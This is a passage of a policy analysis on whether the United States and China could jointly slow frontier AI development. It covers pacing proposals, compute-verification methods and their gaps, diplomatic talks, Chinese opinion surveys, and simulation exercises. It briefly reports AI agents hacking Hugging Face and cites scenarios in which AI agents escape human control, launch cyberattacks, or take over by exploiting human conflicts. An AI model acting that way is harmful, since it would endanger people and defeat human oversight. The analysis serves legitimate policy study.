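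Governments may find it easier to agree on a trigger for a future slowdown than on an immediate one, because neither has to give up anything until the trigger is met. The danger is that they wait for an accident that is too large to recover from. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which was arguably a warning. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training for a while, and the two governments later agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, but neither government slowed its developers. With a written trigger, officials would have had a plan to follow, though they might have argued over whether an attack that hurt nobody and did little economic damage was serious enough to meet it.

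### What Amodei asks of the United States before China agrees

Amodei wants American companies to start before China has agreed to anything. In January 2026 he still thought a slowdown was basically impossible, because autocracies would keep going if democracies slowed, as Puel (2026) recounts in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. By September 12, AI's growing ability to build its own successors and the Hugging Face attack had changed his mind. Amodei then proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

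1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. The evaluators check safety practices, report incidents and examine how companies train their models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

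Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators immediately, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Puel describes this as a modest step and the first time a laboratory has committed to unilateral measures. Evaluators make a slowdown easier to verify, but a company can admit them without slowing down.

Amodei also wants the US government to act before China agrees. He wants it to require other frontier companies to admit evaluators. It would probably also have to grant antitrust exemptions, because rival companies can't normally agree on how fast to develop their products. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* (2026) reports that he wants tighter controls on chips, distillation and the theft of model weights. These would protect the American lead over China. He thinks the size of that lead limits how much democracies can slow down.

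Under Amodei's plan, the United States would therefore slow down alone up to a point, and any further slowdown would depend on an agreement with China. The American lead is probably too short for the delay he wants, so much of that delay would have to come from the agreement. Yet he offers China little for joining. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Chinese negotiators regard those controls as an attempt to hold their country back, and they would have to accept both the controls and a slower pace.

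The November essay also outlines American legislation, including speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Congress could pass such a law without waiting for China. Amodei still considers a complete stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

### What each side would give up

The Center for American Progress asked for the smallest concessions. Before the September talks, it proposed five results:

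- an emergency line for urgent safety concerns
- a shared definition of a genuine security threat
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
- open publication of research on aligning and controlling AI
- a joint statement by Trump and Xi about the risk of losing control

None of these would slow either country down. The think tank wanted the United States to move first by briefing Chinese officials on the Hugging Face attack and letting them ask questions. American negotiators would then ask outright whether China was open to pacing.

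In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, on Continuations, the venture capitalist Albert Wenger proposes that the United States and China cap the gigawatts of data centre capacity they add. He expects self-improving AI to depend on massive additions of capacity, so he thinks even a crude cap would delay it considerably. He also thinks companies would benefit, because data centre costs keep growing while customers are years away from absorbing what current models can do.

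The cap's effect on the American lead would depend on how the two sides wrote it. Suppose the United States has 72 units of compute and China has 10, in line with their shares of the world total. If each may add 10 units, the American advantage falls from 7.2 to 1 to about 4 to 1. If each may grow by the same percentage, the advantage stays at 7.2 to 1, and Chinese officials would have good reason to say that the deal locked them into second place. China would also get less computing from each gigawatt, because its chips are generally less efficient. Unless the cap also covered chips, both countries could gain computing power without using more electricity by replacing old chips with more efficient ones.

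The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, researchers at MIRI, would require much more. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous AI research, but people would keep access to current, safe applications. Both countries would have to stop pursuing superintelligence until they could develop it without catastrophic risk. The research restrictions address a weakness of any cap on power or chips, since better methods get more out of the same hardware. But they are harder to enforce than a cap on chips, which inspectors can count.

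The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a scenario for a managed slowdown, reportedly has the two countries reach an agreement in 2029 and pause from 2035 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview about the plan, write that even with the slowdown, economic growth would roughly double every year and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. An agreement in 2029 would come too late for the dangers that Amodei expects within a year, so the two countries would need some other protection until then.

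### If China refuses

Peter Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place, a problem that most of the other proposals leave for later. He therefore wants the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling", or holding back China's progress, to get mutual limits.

| Proposal | First American step | If China refuses |
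|---|---|---|
| Pacing the Frontier letter | Support work on tools for pacing | Not addressed, though some of the work could continue |
| Amodei | Admit evaluators, coordinate with democracies, tighten controls | Democracies slow down only as far as their lead allows |
| Center for American Progress | Brief China on the Hugging Face attack | Other countries, companies and civil society keep the dialogue alive |
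| Wenger's power cap | Negotiate a cap with China | Not addressed |
| Scher and colleagues | Form a coalition with China | The coalition lacks one of its two leaders |
| Plan A | Reach an agreement with China | A weaker plan or a race |
| Salib | Threaten to throttle China | Carry out the threat |

Only Salib's proposal would impose a new penalty on China for refusing. Amodei would keep export controls whether or not China agreed to slow down. Under Wenger's plan and the draft treaty, a refusal would return both countries to the race, which would deter a Chinese government only if it preferred a joint slowdown to racing.

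In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, China gets 4 by advancing alone and 3 by joining a pause. A threat could change its choice by cutting the 4 to less than 3, and a reward could do so by raising the 3 above 4. Chip controls could serve as either, but Washington would have to be willing to relax them in return for a slowdown. Relaxing them would make it harder for the United States to stay ahead if the deal collapsed. Amodei and Salib disagree most sharply on this point, since Amodei treats the controls as protection and Salib treats throttling as something to bargain with.

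The events of 2025 partly support Salib, because American and Chinese threats ended in a truce. But China first responded to the pressure by cutting off rare earths, and it might do so again. An American threat to throttle China could also convince Chinese leaders that the request for a slowdown was always about dominance.

Some measures would be worth taking even without reciprocity. The Center for American Progress points out that if American laboratories alone published their research on controlling AI, Chinese developers could still build it into the open-weight models that people download worldwide. Its advice to publish covers only alignment and control research, because it expects China to exploit other American technology.

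Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, took a position between pure competition and these plans. Beall (2025) told Congress that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". He wanted the United States to keep out-competing China commercially and militarily, but also to open narrow talks on superintelligence, which might lead to a deal if both sides could verify it. Under his proposal, American policy would hardly change if China refused.

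### Whether the two sides could verify a deal

The employees who signed the July letter wrote that the world lacks the tools for deliberate pacing. IFP recommends that American officials use their talks with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. Some of the tools already exist, but they are better at showing where computing takes place than what it is used for.

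Large data centres are the easiest thing to check. Wenger points out that sites of a gigawatt or more are visible from space and give off unmistakable heat. Countries would declare these sites, and satellite images would be used to look for any they had left out.

A gigawatt threshold is far too high to catch a single training run, though. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, with the equivalent of about 81,000 H100 chips, could in theory finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 36 days. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic says most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less computing than that. At 1.3 kilowatts a chip, 81,000 H100s need about 105 megawatts. A gigawatt could power about 770,000 of them, enough to finish the same run in under four days. An agreement that covered only gigawatt sites would therefore allow serious training runs at sites a tenth as large, which are more numerous and easier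 to pass off as ordinary data centres.

Wenger would also count chips, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium and plutonium. He thinks advanced chips would be easier to track because they pass through only a few factories. That may be true of future production, but a count would start from a poor estimate of what China already has. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (90% range). The difference could fill 16 data centres the size of Horinger. China also makes its own chips, which American inspectors could count only if Beijing let them into the factories.

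Power monitoring helps investigators detect undeclared chips. A hidden cluster still draws electricity and gives off heat, so investigators can compare the power a site uses with the chips its owner has declared. Power readings could show whether a country had switched its chips off or had built more than it was allowed, but not whether it had stopped training, because a data centre serving customers can use as much power as one training a new model.

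To check what chips are being used for, inspectors would have to examine the computations themselves. One approach is for operators to record what their chips are doing and for inspectors to rerun short, randomly chosen stretches on a machine that both sides trust. If the results differ from the record, the operator may have been training a model while claiming to serve customers.

The chance of catching a violation depends heavily on the number of checks. Suppose China has about two million H100-equivalents and secretly uses 81,000 of them for 36 days, or 0.4% of the country's chip time for the year. If each check examines a random chip at a random moment, and always exposes a violation when it lands on one, 60 checks have a 21% chance of finding the run. A 90% chance requires about 575 checks, or 11 a week. An automated system could manage that more easily than visiting inspectors, but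 it would find nothing on chips that China had not declared. Timing also matters because, as in Gan's monitoring game, a late discovery may leave the other country too little time to respond.

A physical check would reveal less, because inspectors could confirm that an operator had removed the fastest connections between its chips without seeing any of its data. Training a large model from scratch usually requires very fast connections among thousands of chips, while serving customers requires far fewer. Removing these connections would do less to stop post-training, much of which can run on loosely connected chips. Post-training produced some of the largest recent Chinese gains.

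All inspections face the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, because an inspector who can confirm compliance may also learn secrets. Amodei's embedded evaluators would make this problem extreme if they came from a rival country. An American company can give employee-like access to METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates models, and rely on confidentiality agreements. It would be very unlikely to give Chinese officials the same access, and DeepSeek would not welcome American officials. Embedded evaluators can therefore convince the US government that an American company has slowed down, but the Chinese government would have to trust the evaluators' reports.

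Automatic checks could limit what each side learns, as a sensor at a Soviet missile factory once did. A monitoring device might report only whether a sample of work matched its description. Both governments would have to trust the device, and Beijing, which suspected a back door in Nvidia's H20 chip, would probably suspect American monitoring equipment too. The two countries would therefore have to design and test the device together, which could take longer than the American lead lasts.

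Wenger is encouraged by nuclear non-proliferation, which also relies on declared sites, accounting and inspections, and which he says has held for over fifty years. But the international inspectors in that system mainly check countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and do not police the American and Russian arsenals. Under an AI agreement, the United States and China would have to open their most valuable facilities to each other. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted little inspection of this kind until the 1980s.

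The two sides could probably verify a limit on very large new data centres soon, without many inspectors. They could verify a limit on total chips only roughly. A ban on training stronger models would require checks that rival states have never used on each other's data centres, and a ban on research would be even harder to verify.

### What the two governments have discussed

From 2024 to late 2026, talks between the United States and China covered communication, testing and military decisions. Neither government agreed to slow AI development.

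After officials met in Geneva in May 2024, both governments said they had exchanged views on the risks of AI, and China objected to American restrictions. Unnamed people familiar with the meeting said instead that China had refused to discuss safety while the chip controls remained. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not require either country to give up a model, a chip or a weapon, and they could not easily check each other's compliance because no government lets a rival examine how it would order a nuclear strike.

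Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, while their officials were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models, and the two sides planned further talks on AI before Xi's visit to the United States in September. American officials came to those talks with modest aims. According to Reuters reporting cited by the Center for American Progress, they wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, and suggested asking AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information. China had made a potentially stronger proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. Such regulation could include limits on the speed of AI development, but the wording does not commit either country to them.

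*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent focused on an emergency channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. Late on September 25, the White House announced that the two countries would hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and would open a channel for incidents. They also agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "artificial intelligence".

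The announcement left open what would count as an incident and what each side would have to tell the other. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security. If an American AI system escaped and attacked Chinese computers, a prompt warning through such a channel might persuade Beijing that the American government had not ordered the attack. But hotlines between the two countries have a mixed history, and either side can leave a call unanswered.

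The channel and the regular dialogue resemble two of the Center for American Progress's five proposals. The dialogue could eventually cover pacing, but American officials have already tried to limit its scope. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that talks with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Amodei nevertheless welcomed the incident hotline.

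Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and Trump announced the next day that they would agree on "joint guardrails". Their understanding was about using AI in military decisions, so it was closer to the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons than to any of the proposals for pacing. It is unclear whether officials held the separate exchange the White House had promised by November.

Trump and Xi could meet again at the G20 summit, which the United States is due to host in Miami in mid-December. The summit is unlikely to produce a limit on frontier development. Stan notes that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and the principles it presented to G20 ministers in September would reserve new regulation for novel problems. The Center for American Progress hopes that losing control of AI could count as a novel problem.

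## Surveys, expert statements and simulation exercises

People outside the Chinese government can speak more frankly about slowing AI than its negotiators can, because what they say doesn't commit Beijing to anything. Pollsters have asked some of them whether they would support a pause. No published poll seems to have asked whether China should slow down if the United States does, which would be the most direct test of Bessent's claim.

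### Chinese and American opinion on a pause

On March 29, 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Within a week, two Chinese research centres had put the idea to 566 people across the country in an anonymous online questionnaire. These are the main results from CLAI and CAIEG's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023):

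| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 27% |
| Pause all research on large models for six months | 6% |
| Do not support a pause | 31% |
| Do not believe a pause would be effective | 30% |

Supporters of either kind of pause outnumbered opponents by only 187 to 173. The respondents were probably not typical of the Chinese public, since 92% already knew about giant AI models. Of those who worked on large models, 46% opposed a pause. But more than a quarter of AI researchers supported one, a share not far below that of other respondents.

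The respondents agreed much more about regulation. About 91% wanted a compulsory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services, as did 81% of those who worked on such models. Many opponents of a pause wrote that China should develop AI and govern it at the same time, which is also the official position. Others thought a real stop was impossible or large models were overrated. CLAI and CAIEG do not list fear of falling behind the United States among the main objections.

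Zeng Yi, who co-wrote the survey, spoke at the US Capitol three years later and called for global efforts to slow AI. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey among Chinese AI researchers, so the best evidence of their views on a pause predates DeepSeek's R1, self-improving models and the Hugging Face attack.

Students at elite Chinese universities were somewhat less favourable. In a 2024 poll, 35% supported a worldwide pause and 43% opposed one, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*. They ranked AI last among possible existential threats to humanity. A longer account of the poll on the Effective Altruism Forum reports that 61% believed AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated, while 26% thought it would be safe regardless. Some students must therefore have thought cooperation was necessary for safety without supporting a pause.

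Americans are more willing than Chinese people to pause AI development and much less enthusiastic about AI in general. In 2023 polling of American adults, supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents in every demographic group examined. More than 85% of Chinese respondents consider AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans, according to Stanford figures in Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*. In an Edelman poll covered by Semafor's *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'* (2025), 54% of people in China and 17% in the United States said they embraced greater use of AI.

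American voters who are cautious about AI may still object to another country taking the lead. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June, and only 22% said it was not too important, or not at all important, for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. A politician who proposed a slowdown would have to persuade people who want AI to be safe and also want the United States to lead.

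Chinese enthusiasm for AI is hard to interpret. The government promotes AI, and some respondents may hesitate to contradict it even in an anonymous poll. Asterisk suggests that people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s may embrace a new technology because they fear being left behind. Such people might be relieved if AI advanced more slowly.

Public opinion probably matters less to Beijing's decision than to Washington's. The Chinese government destroyed much of the private tutoring industry without seeking public approval, and it could slow AI the same way, though the polls suggest it would face little public pressure to do so.

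### Scientists who have called for limits

Several of China's best-known computer scientists have gone further than the public. Before the first global AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023, a group that included the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao signed a statement warning that advanced AI would endanger humanity's existence within decades. They called for an international regulator, compulsory registration of advanced systems and built-in shutdown procedures, and wanted developers to spend 30% of their research budgets on safety.

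Chinese and Western scientists have continued to meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on red lines that AI should not cross. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), an American student's prize essay, builds on that agreement and proposes three red lines for the US and Chinese governments: no AI should improve itself without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks on its own.

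The rule on self-improvement is the most relevant to a slowdown. It would slow development considerably if people had to examine each improvement before the AI could continue, but might hardly slow it if they could approve improvements in bulk. Under the essay's proposal, the two countries' AI safety institutes would define self-improvement.

In October 2025, Yao and Zhang Yaqin, the founder of Tsinghua's AI institute, signed a Future of Life Institute statement. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Both men therefore favour mutual restraint on the most advanced AI, but signing doesn't commit them to the view that China should copy an American pause or slow down before anyone is close to superintelligence.

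Signatories are unlikely to be typical of Chinese scientists, because people who worry about AI are more likely to sign. Others have been more hopeful, at least at times. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes a paper in which the computer scientist Huang Tiejun hoped that humanity might merge into the evolution of a "superbrain", though he admitted it was unclear "whether we'll encounter angels or devils". He later co-wrote a paper on reducing the security risks of artificial general intelligence.

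The worried scientists have some influence. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the government-supported China AI Safety and Development Association to a small group of scientists who became concerned in the late 2010s. Prominent members of China's AI community then took part in international meetings and signed a global statement on the risk of extinction. Xue Lan, who joined Zeng at the Capitol, advises the government directly. Zeng has briefed the UN Security Council, where he warned that AI could cause human extinction "in the short-term and the long-term", according to MIRI.

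Scientists can influence safety institutions more easily than the speed of development. Chinese leaders give up little by funding safety research and sending scientists to conferences, while a slowdown would conflict with their economic plans. The scientists' statements show that Beijing could cite respected domestic experts if it wanted to join a slowdown, but not that those experts could persuade it to join.

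### What Chinese scholars wanted from the 2026 talks

Shortly before China and the United States announced in May 2026 that they would start talks on AI, Chinese scholars proposed modest forms of cooperation. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises what several of them published that week. None of the proposals it describes would slow frontier AI development.

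Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic". She preferred exchanges on how to test models, a shared vocabulary for risks and a way to communicate about accidents, because one government might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. A May 2026 text from Tsinghua CISS argues that talk of an "AI race" makes cooperation look like a concession. It recommends "incremental trust-building" and cites Cold War hotlines and arms control.

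Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to extend the 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, and to add detailed procedures for assessing risk. He considered a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. If he is right, a ban on training stronger models is presumably even less realistic.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University made reciprocity her first principle, meaning that each side should share information about accidents, methods of testing models and ways to detect deepfakes. She also wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States had defined alone. A US offer to slow down would face this objection if Washington set the conditions by itself, even if they were fair.

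The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank that Western analysts generally regard as an arm of the Ministry of State Security, came closest to treating advanced AI as a problem that China and the United States must solve together. It warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argued that only the two countries could lead the world to an effective response. Because of its connections, CICIR's views are more likely than a university scholar's to resemble what officials are reading, but they are not government policy.

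Scholars may recommend small steps because they think larger ones are impossible or know that officials would reject them. Either way, the people most likely to advise Beijing on the talks were preparing it to exchange information and manage accidents, not to respond to an American offer of a joint slowdown.

### What happens when players act out the choice

In a simulation exercise, or tabletop exercise, players act as governments and companies and respond to an invented sequence of events. The organisers can offer a slowdown to the players representing China and see what they do, which nobody has tried with the Chinese government.

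| Exercise | Games | Who played China | Restraint between the two countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | A team of participants | Agreements emerged, but were hard to sustain |
| AI Futures Project, with a worried United States | 1 | A participant | The United States offered a pause and China accepted |
| AI Futures Project, with a worried China | 1 | A participant | China wanted a deal and the United States would not make one |
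| RAND's Two Moonshots | 6 | Nobody | Some players wanted an understanding with China |
| RAND's Robot Insurgency | 4 | Nobody | Players wanted China's help against a rogue AI |

Intelligence Rising, a simulation game about AI races, usually has four teams, two playing governments such as the United States and China and two playing companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A game takes four or five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years. International agreements and the difficulty of making them last were recurring themes. Facilitators' impressions are better evidence of general patterns than of how often one team matched another's restraint, so the games don't provide a rate of reciprocation.

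The AI Futures Project has also run many exercises, including roughly 25 while writing its scenario AI 2027, according to *AI 2027*, a teaching guide to the scenario. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI in one of them. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, he explains that each half-hour round represented a few months and that the AI became more capable from round to round.

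A participant in two of the project's other exercises has described how they ended. One resembled Plan A, the managed slowdown that the group recommends. The American president, who was unusually competent and worried about AI, proposed a pause. If talks failed, the United States could resume racing and would probably win, so China was willing to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal, but even countries friendly to it, such as Brazil, were afraid to oppose the United States. The two powers paused, and humans stayed in control.

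In the other exercise, China was the competent and worried country, and it considered both an AI takeover and American dominance unacceptable. The other players acted as they expected their real counterparts would. China had little to offer a United States that was ahead and unconcerned about a takeover, and the game began only about nine months before superintelligence. There was no pause, and the AIs won easily, partly by exploiting conflicts between humans, who by then relied on AI advisers. Some of those involved thought China should have pressed for a deal earlier and more aggressively.

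Restraint therefore succeeded only in the game where the leading country proposed it. Two games are too few to establish a pattern, and the organisers had decided in advance which government would be worried. China's acceptance in the Plan A game is more informative because it was a choice, but it depended on the belief that China would otherwise lose. That fits Bessent's view that China is willing to negotiate because the United States is ahead. A Chinese government that expected to catch up during a pause might have demanded better terms. The offer was also for a joint pause, so the game doesn't show whether China would have followed an unconditional American pause.

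### RAND's crisis exercises

Every player in RAND's exercises was on the American side. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs in which participants advised the president after learning that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Participants who worried most about falling behind wanted to hinder China or speed up American development, while those who worried more about safety were prepared to give up some of the American advantage to reach an entente with China.

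The game-theory models produce the same division. The scenario also assumes a Chinese crash programme, though there is little sign that China has one. Players might have been more willing to slow down if they had read China's published plans instead.

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) simulated a different crisis four times with a total of 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials or staff. In the scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, robots and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators trace it to AI agents that have escaped human control and are spreading around the world.

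The players' attitude to China depended almost entirely on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had launched it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down computer networks. They could not prepare for both, because a military mobilisation near Taiwan would have ruined any chance of cooperation.

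Many proposals for a slowdown rely on an accident to bring the two governments together. These exercises suggest that an accident could instead divide them if they spent the first week suspecting each other. The incident channel announced in September could help prevent this.

RAND's Rich Girven describes the exercises as "a growing empirical base" for learning how people reason about AGI. That is reasonable for American officials, some of whom have played roles they once held, but much less so for Chinese leaders. Even in games that include China, the players are probably mostly Westerners, who can only act on what they already believe about Beijing. For example, someone playing China who thinks its leaders are frightened will accept offers that someone who thinks they are ambitious would exploit.

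Xiao has suggested a way to improve on this. Her proposals for cooperation in May included "joint or parallel scenario exercises on AI-related risks". Chinese and American teams, each including advisers to its own government, could play the same crisis separately and then compare their decisions. Chinese players might posture, as they might in any official meeting, but American officials could at least learn whether the Chinese team rejected offers that Westerners playing China had accepted.

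## Whether states other than China could exploit an American slowdown

Even if China agreed to slow down or failed to catch up, another country might use an American slowdown to overtake the United States, but no other country is close today. Most have few chips, and American law can apply to nearly all the chips they do have.

### The compute and models of other countries

Since 2022, about 18% of the world's AI compute has ended up outside the United States and China, based on shares that Epoch AI calculates from customs records. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which counted only the 500 largest AI supercomputers, found about 75% of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. That leaves 10% for all other countries. Epoch AI's figure is probably higher because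 it includes chips in smaller data centres.

Many countries share that remainder. Europe has about 5% of the world total, according to Europe 2031. In *The Compute Coalition*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic. They knew of no major AI chip cluster operating in South Korea, Italy or Australia. Middle-income countries other than China and India have 48% of the world's people but only 1% of the capacity of 500 leading supercomputers, according to the World Bank.

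*Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, which uses Epoch AI's records, shows that almost all the compute used to train frontier models now goes into American and Chinese ones. Rankings of finished models are consistent with this. Chinese models led the open-weight field in early 2026, so models from the French company Mistral were further behind the best American ones than the Chinese models were. In mid-September, models from four American companies were ahead of China's Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index. To exploit an American pause, France, South Korea, Japan or the United Arab Emirates would need a model near the top of that index.

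The formula used earlier for China gives a rough estimate of how long other countries would need to match American compute if the United States stopped adding to its own. The table assumes that better methods cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year.

| | American advantage | Chips grow 2.5× a year | No new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe alone | 14 to 1 | 16 months | 29 months |
| All third countries combined | 4 to 1 | 8 months | 15 months |

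By this calculation, the combined group would catch up faster than China, which would need 12 months with the same chip growth. But these countries have no common project, and American companies own many of the chips in them. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to build a laboratory as good as OpenAI or Anthropic.

### How much depends on American permission

The last column of the table matters because Washington has a lot of control over whether other countries get new chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI (2026). TSMC relies on American equipment and software, so the US government can press it to cut off a customer. Gulf states have already had to wait for American export approvals, and the Middle East Institute lists these delays among the obstacles to their AI plans.

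American companies also own much of the compute that other countries use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A slowdown law that applied to American companies wherever they operate would therefore cover many data centres abroad.

A host government could try to take control of such a data centre but would not necessarily get a working AI project. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between countries where AI companies have their headquarters and countries where the work takes place. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four activities, while its own companies account for one. Neither a headquarters nor local activity gives a government control by itself. Phillips-Robins and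 colleagues add that a model running in a foreign data centre soon falls behind unless its American developer keeps updating it. This dependence would weaken during a pause because the developer would release few updates.

In June 2026, the United States showed how quickly it can cut other countries off from American AI models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on June 12, according to *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI* (Hsiao, 2026). The government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Brookings explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, thinks the administration was acting on domestic cybersecurity concerns and hadn't seriously considered the effect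 on allies.

Anthropic had restored access by early July, but Fortune (2026) argues that foreign customers learned from the order not to rely on American models for anything essential. A slowdown that used similar orders could therefore push allies to build their own models, though they would struggle to pay for them. The five largest American cloud companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and Brookings doubts that any coalition of middle powers could spend nearly as much.

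Some of these countries could do more harm by helping China. The Netherlands and Japan make some of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and South Korea makes advanced chips. If an American slowdown angered them enough that they sold more freely to Chinese companies, they would weaken the controls that limit how fast China can add compute.

### Russia and open-weight models

Russia has the strongest motive to harm the United States but little ability to build a frontier model. Europe 2031's list of countries with announced gigawatt-scale AI projects includes the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, but not Russia.

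But Russia doesn't need to train a frontier model to use one. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so about 20 chips can hold a copy. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, according to Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*. Two thousand H100s could hold about 100 copies of K3, although each copy would need some extra memory to run.

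Russian agencies could retrain an open-weight model to ignore its safeguards, then use it to look for software flaws, write fraudulent messages or forge recordings. K3's failures in the American and British tests suggest it would be of limited use for the most difficult attacks, though its successor did much better on a different test.

How much Russia could gain from an American slowdown depends mainly on China. If the United States paused alone and Chinese companies kept publishing their models' weights, Russia would have models as good as the American ones soon after China did. If both countries paused, Russia could only adapt the last Chinese release.

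American defenders would keep their existing models during a pause and could use it to find and fix flaws before Russia had equally good tools. The pause would help them if they patched their systems faster than Chinese developers improved their models. Russia might also have reason to welcome a pause, since a Russian broadcaster called Anthropic's Mythos "worse than a nuclear bomb", according to The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma*.

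### Whether companies would move abroad

An American company that objected to a slowdown might threaten to leave the country. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks the government could easily stop it. Moving chips abroad counts as an export even if the company still owns them, so the president could forbid it without asking Congress. Under an emergency powers law, the president could also freeze money and block the transfer of model weights. A court has ruled against the tariffs Trump imposed under emergency powers, but Redwood Research argues that a direct ban is legally different because tariffs are taxes.

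A company that abandoned its American assets and started again elsewhere would have to replace millions of chips while Washington pressed manufacturers not to supply it. It would also lose American banks and investors. Leicht reached a similar conclusion in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* after the Pentagon threatened Anthropic's business in early 2026. Some Europeans hoped to attract the company, but it had about a million Amazon chips coming into service at a single project, while Europe's entire public supercomputing network had roughly 57,000 AI chips.

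Both arguments assume that Washington would want to keep the company. It surely would if it had just ordered a slowdown, because a company that left would defeat the purpose. The threat to leave would be more effective before a law passed. Redwood Research notes that AI companies have previously used this threat to resist regulation.

### Whether data centres would move

An American company can build its next data centre abroad and remain American, which is easier than moving an existing laboratory. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated the lifetime value of an identical 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries, allowing for construction costs, electricity, taxes and the time needed to open it. The United Arab Emirates ranked first and the United States second. Delaying the American site by a year cut its estimated value by $543 million, or about 5%, and dropped the United States to fifth,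 behind the Emirates, Finland, India and Canada.

These four countries would be the most likely to gain from a slowdown that delayed American construction, such as a cap on power for new data centres. A pause in training would affect where companies build much less, since they would still need data centres to serve customers.

The Emirates could lose first place. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres there and damaged another in Bahrain. In a scenario with a long war, the Emirates fell to sixth, almost 8% behind the United States. The Gulf may also lack customers for AI training. American frontier laboratories have committed most of their training compute through 2027 to long-term contracts with American companies, according to AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the region.

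Cheap electricity alone is unlikely to attract many data centres to poorer countries. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, modelled trade in computing among 85 countries and found that production costs differ by only 12% to 20%, because all of them pay similar prices for chips. Customers' distrust or expensive loans can easily outweigh a saving of that size.

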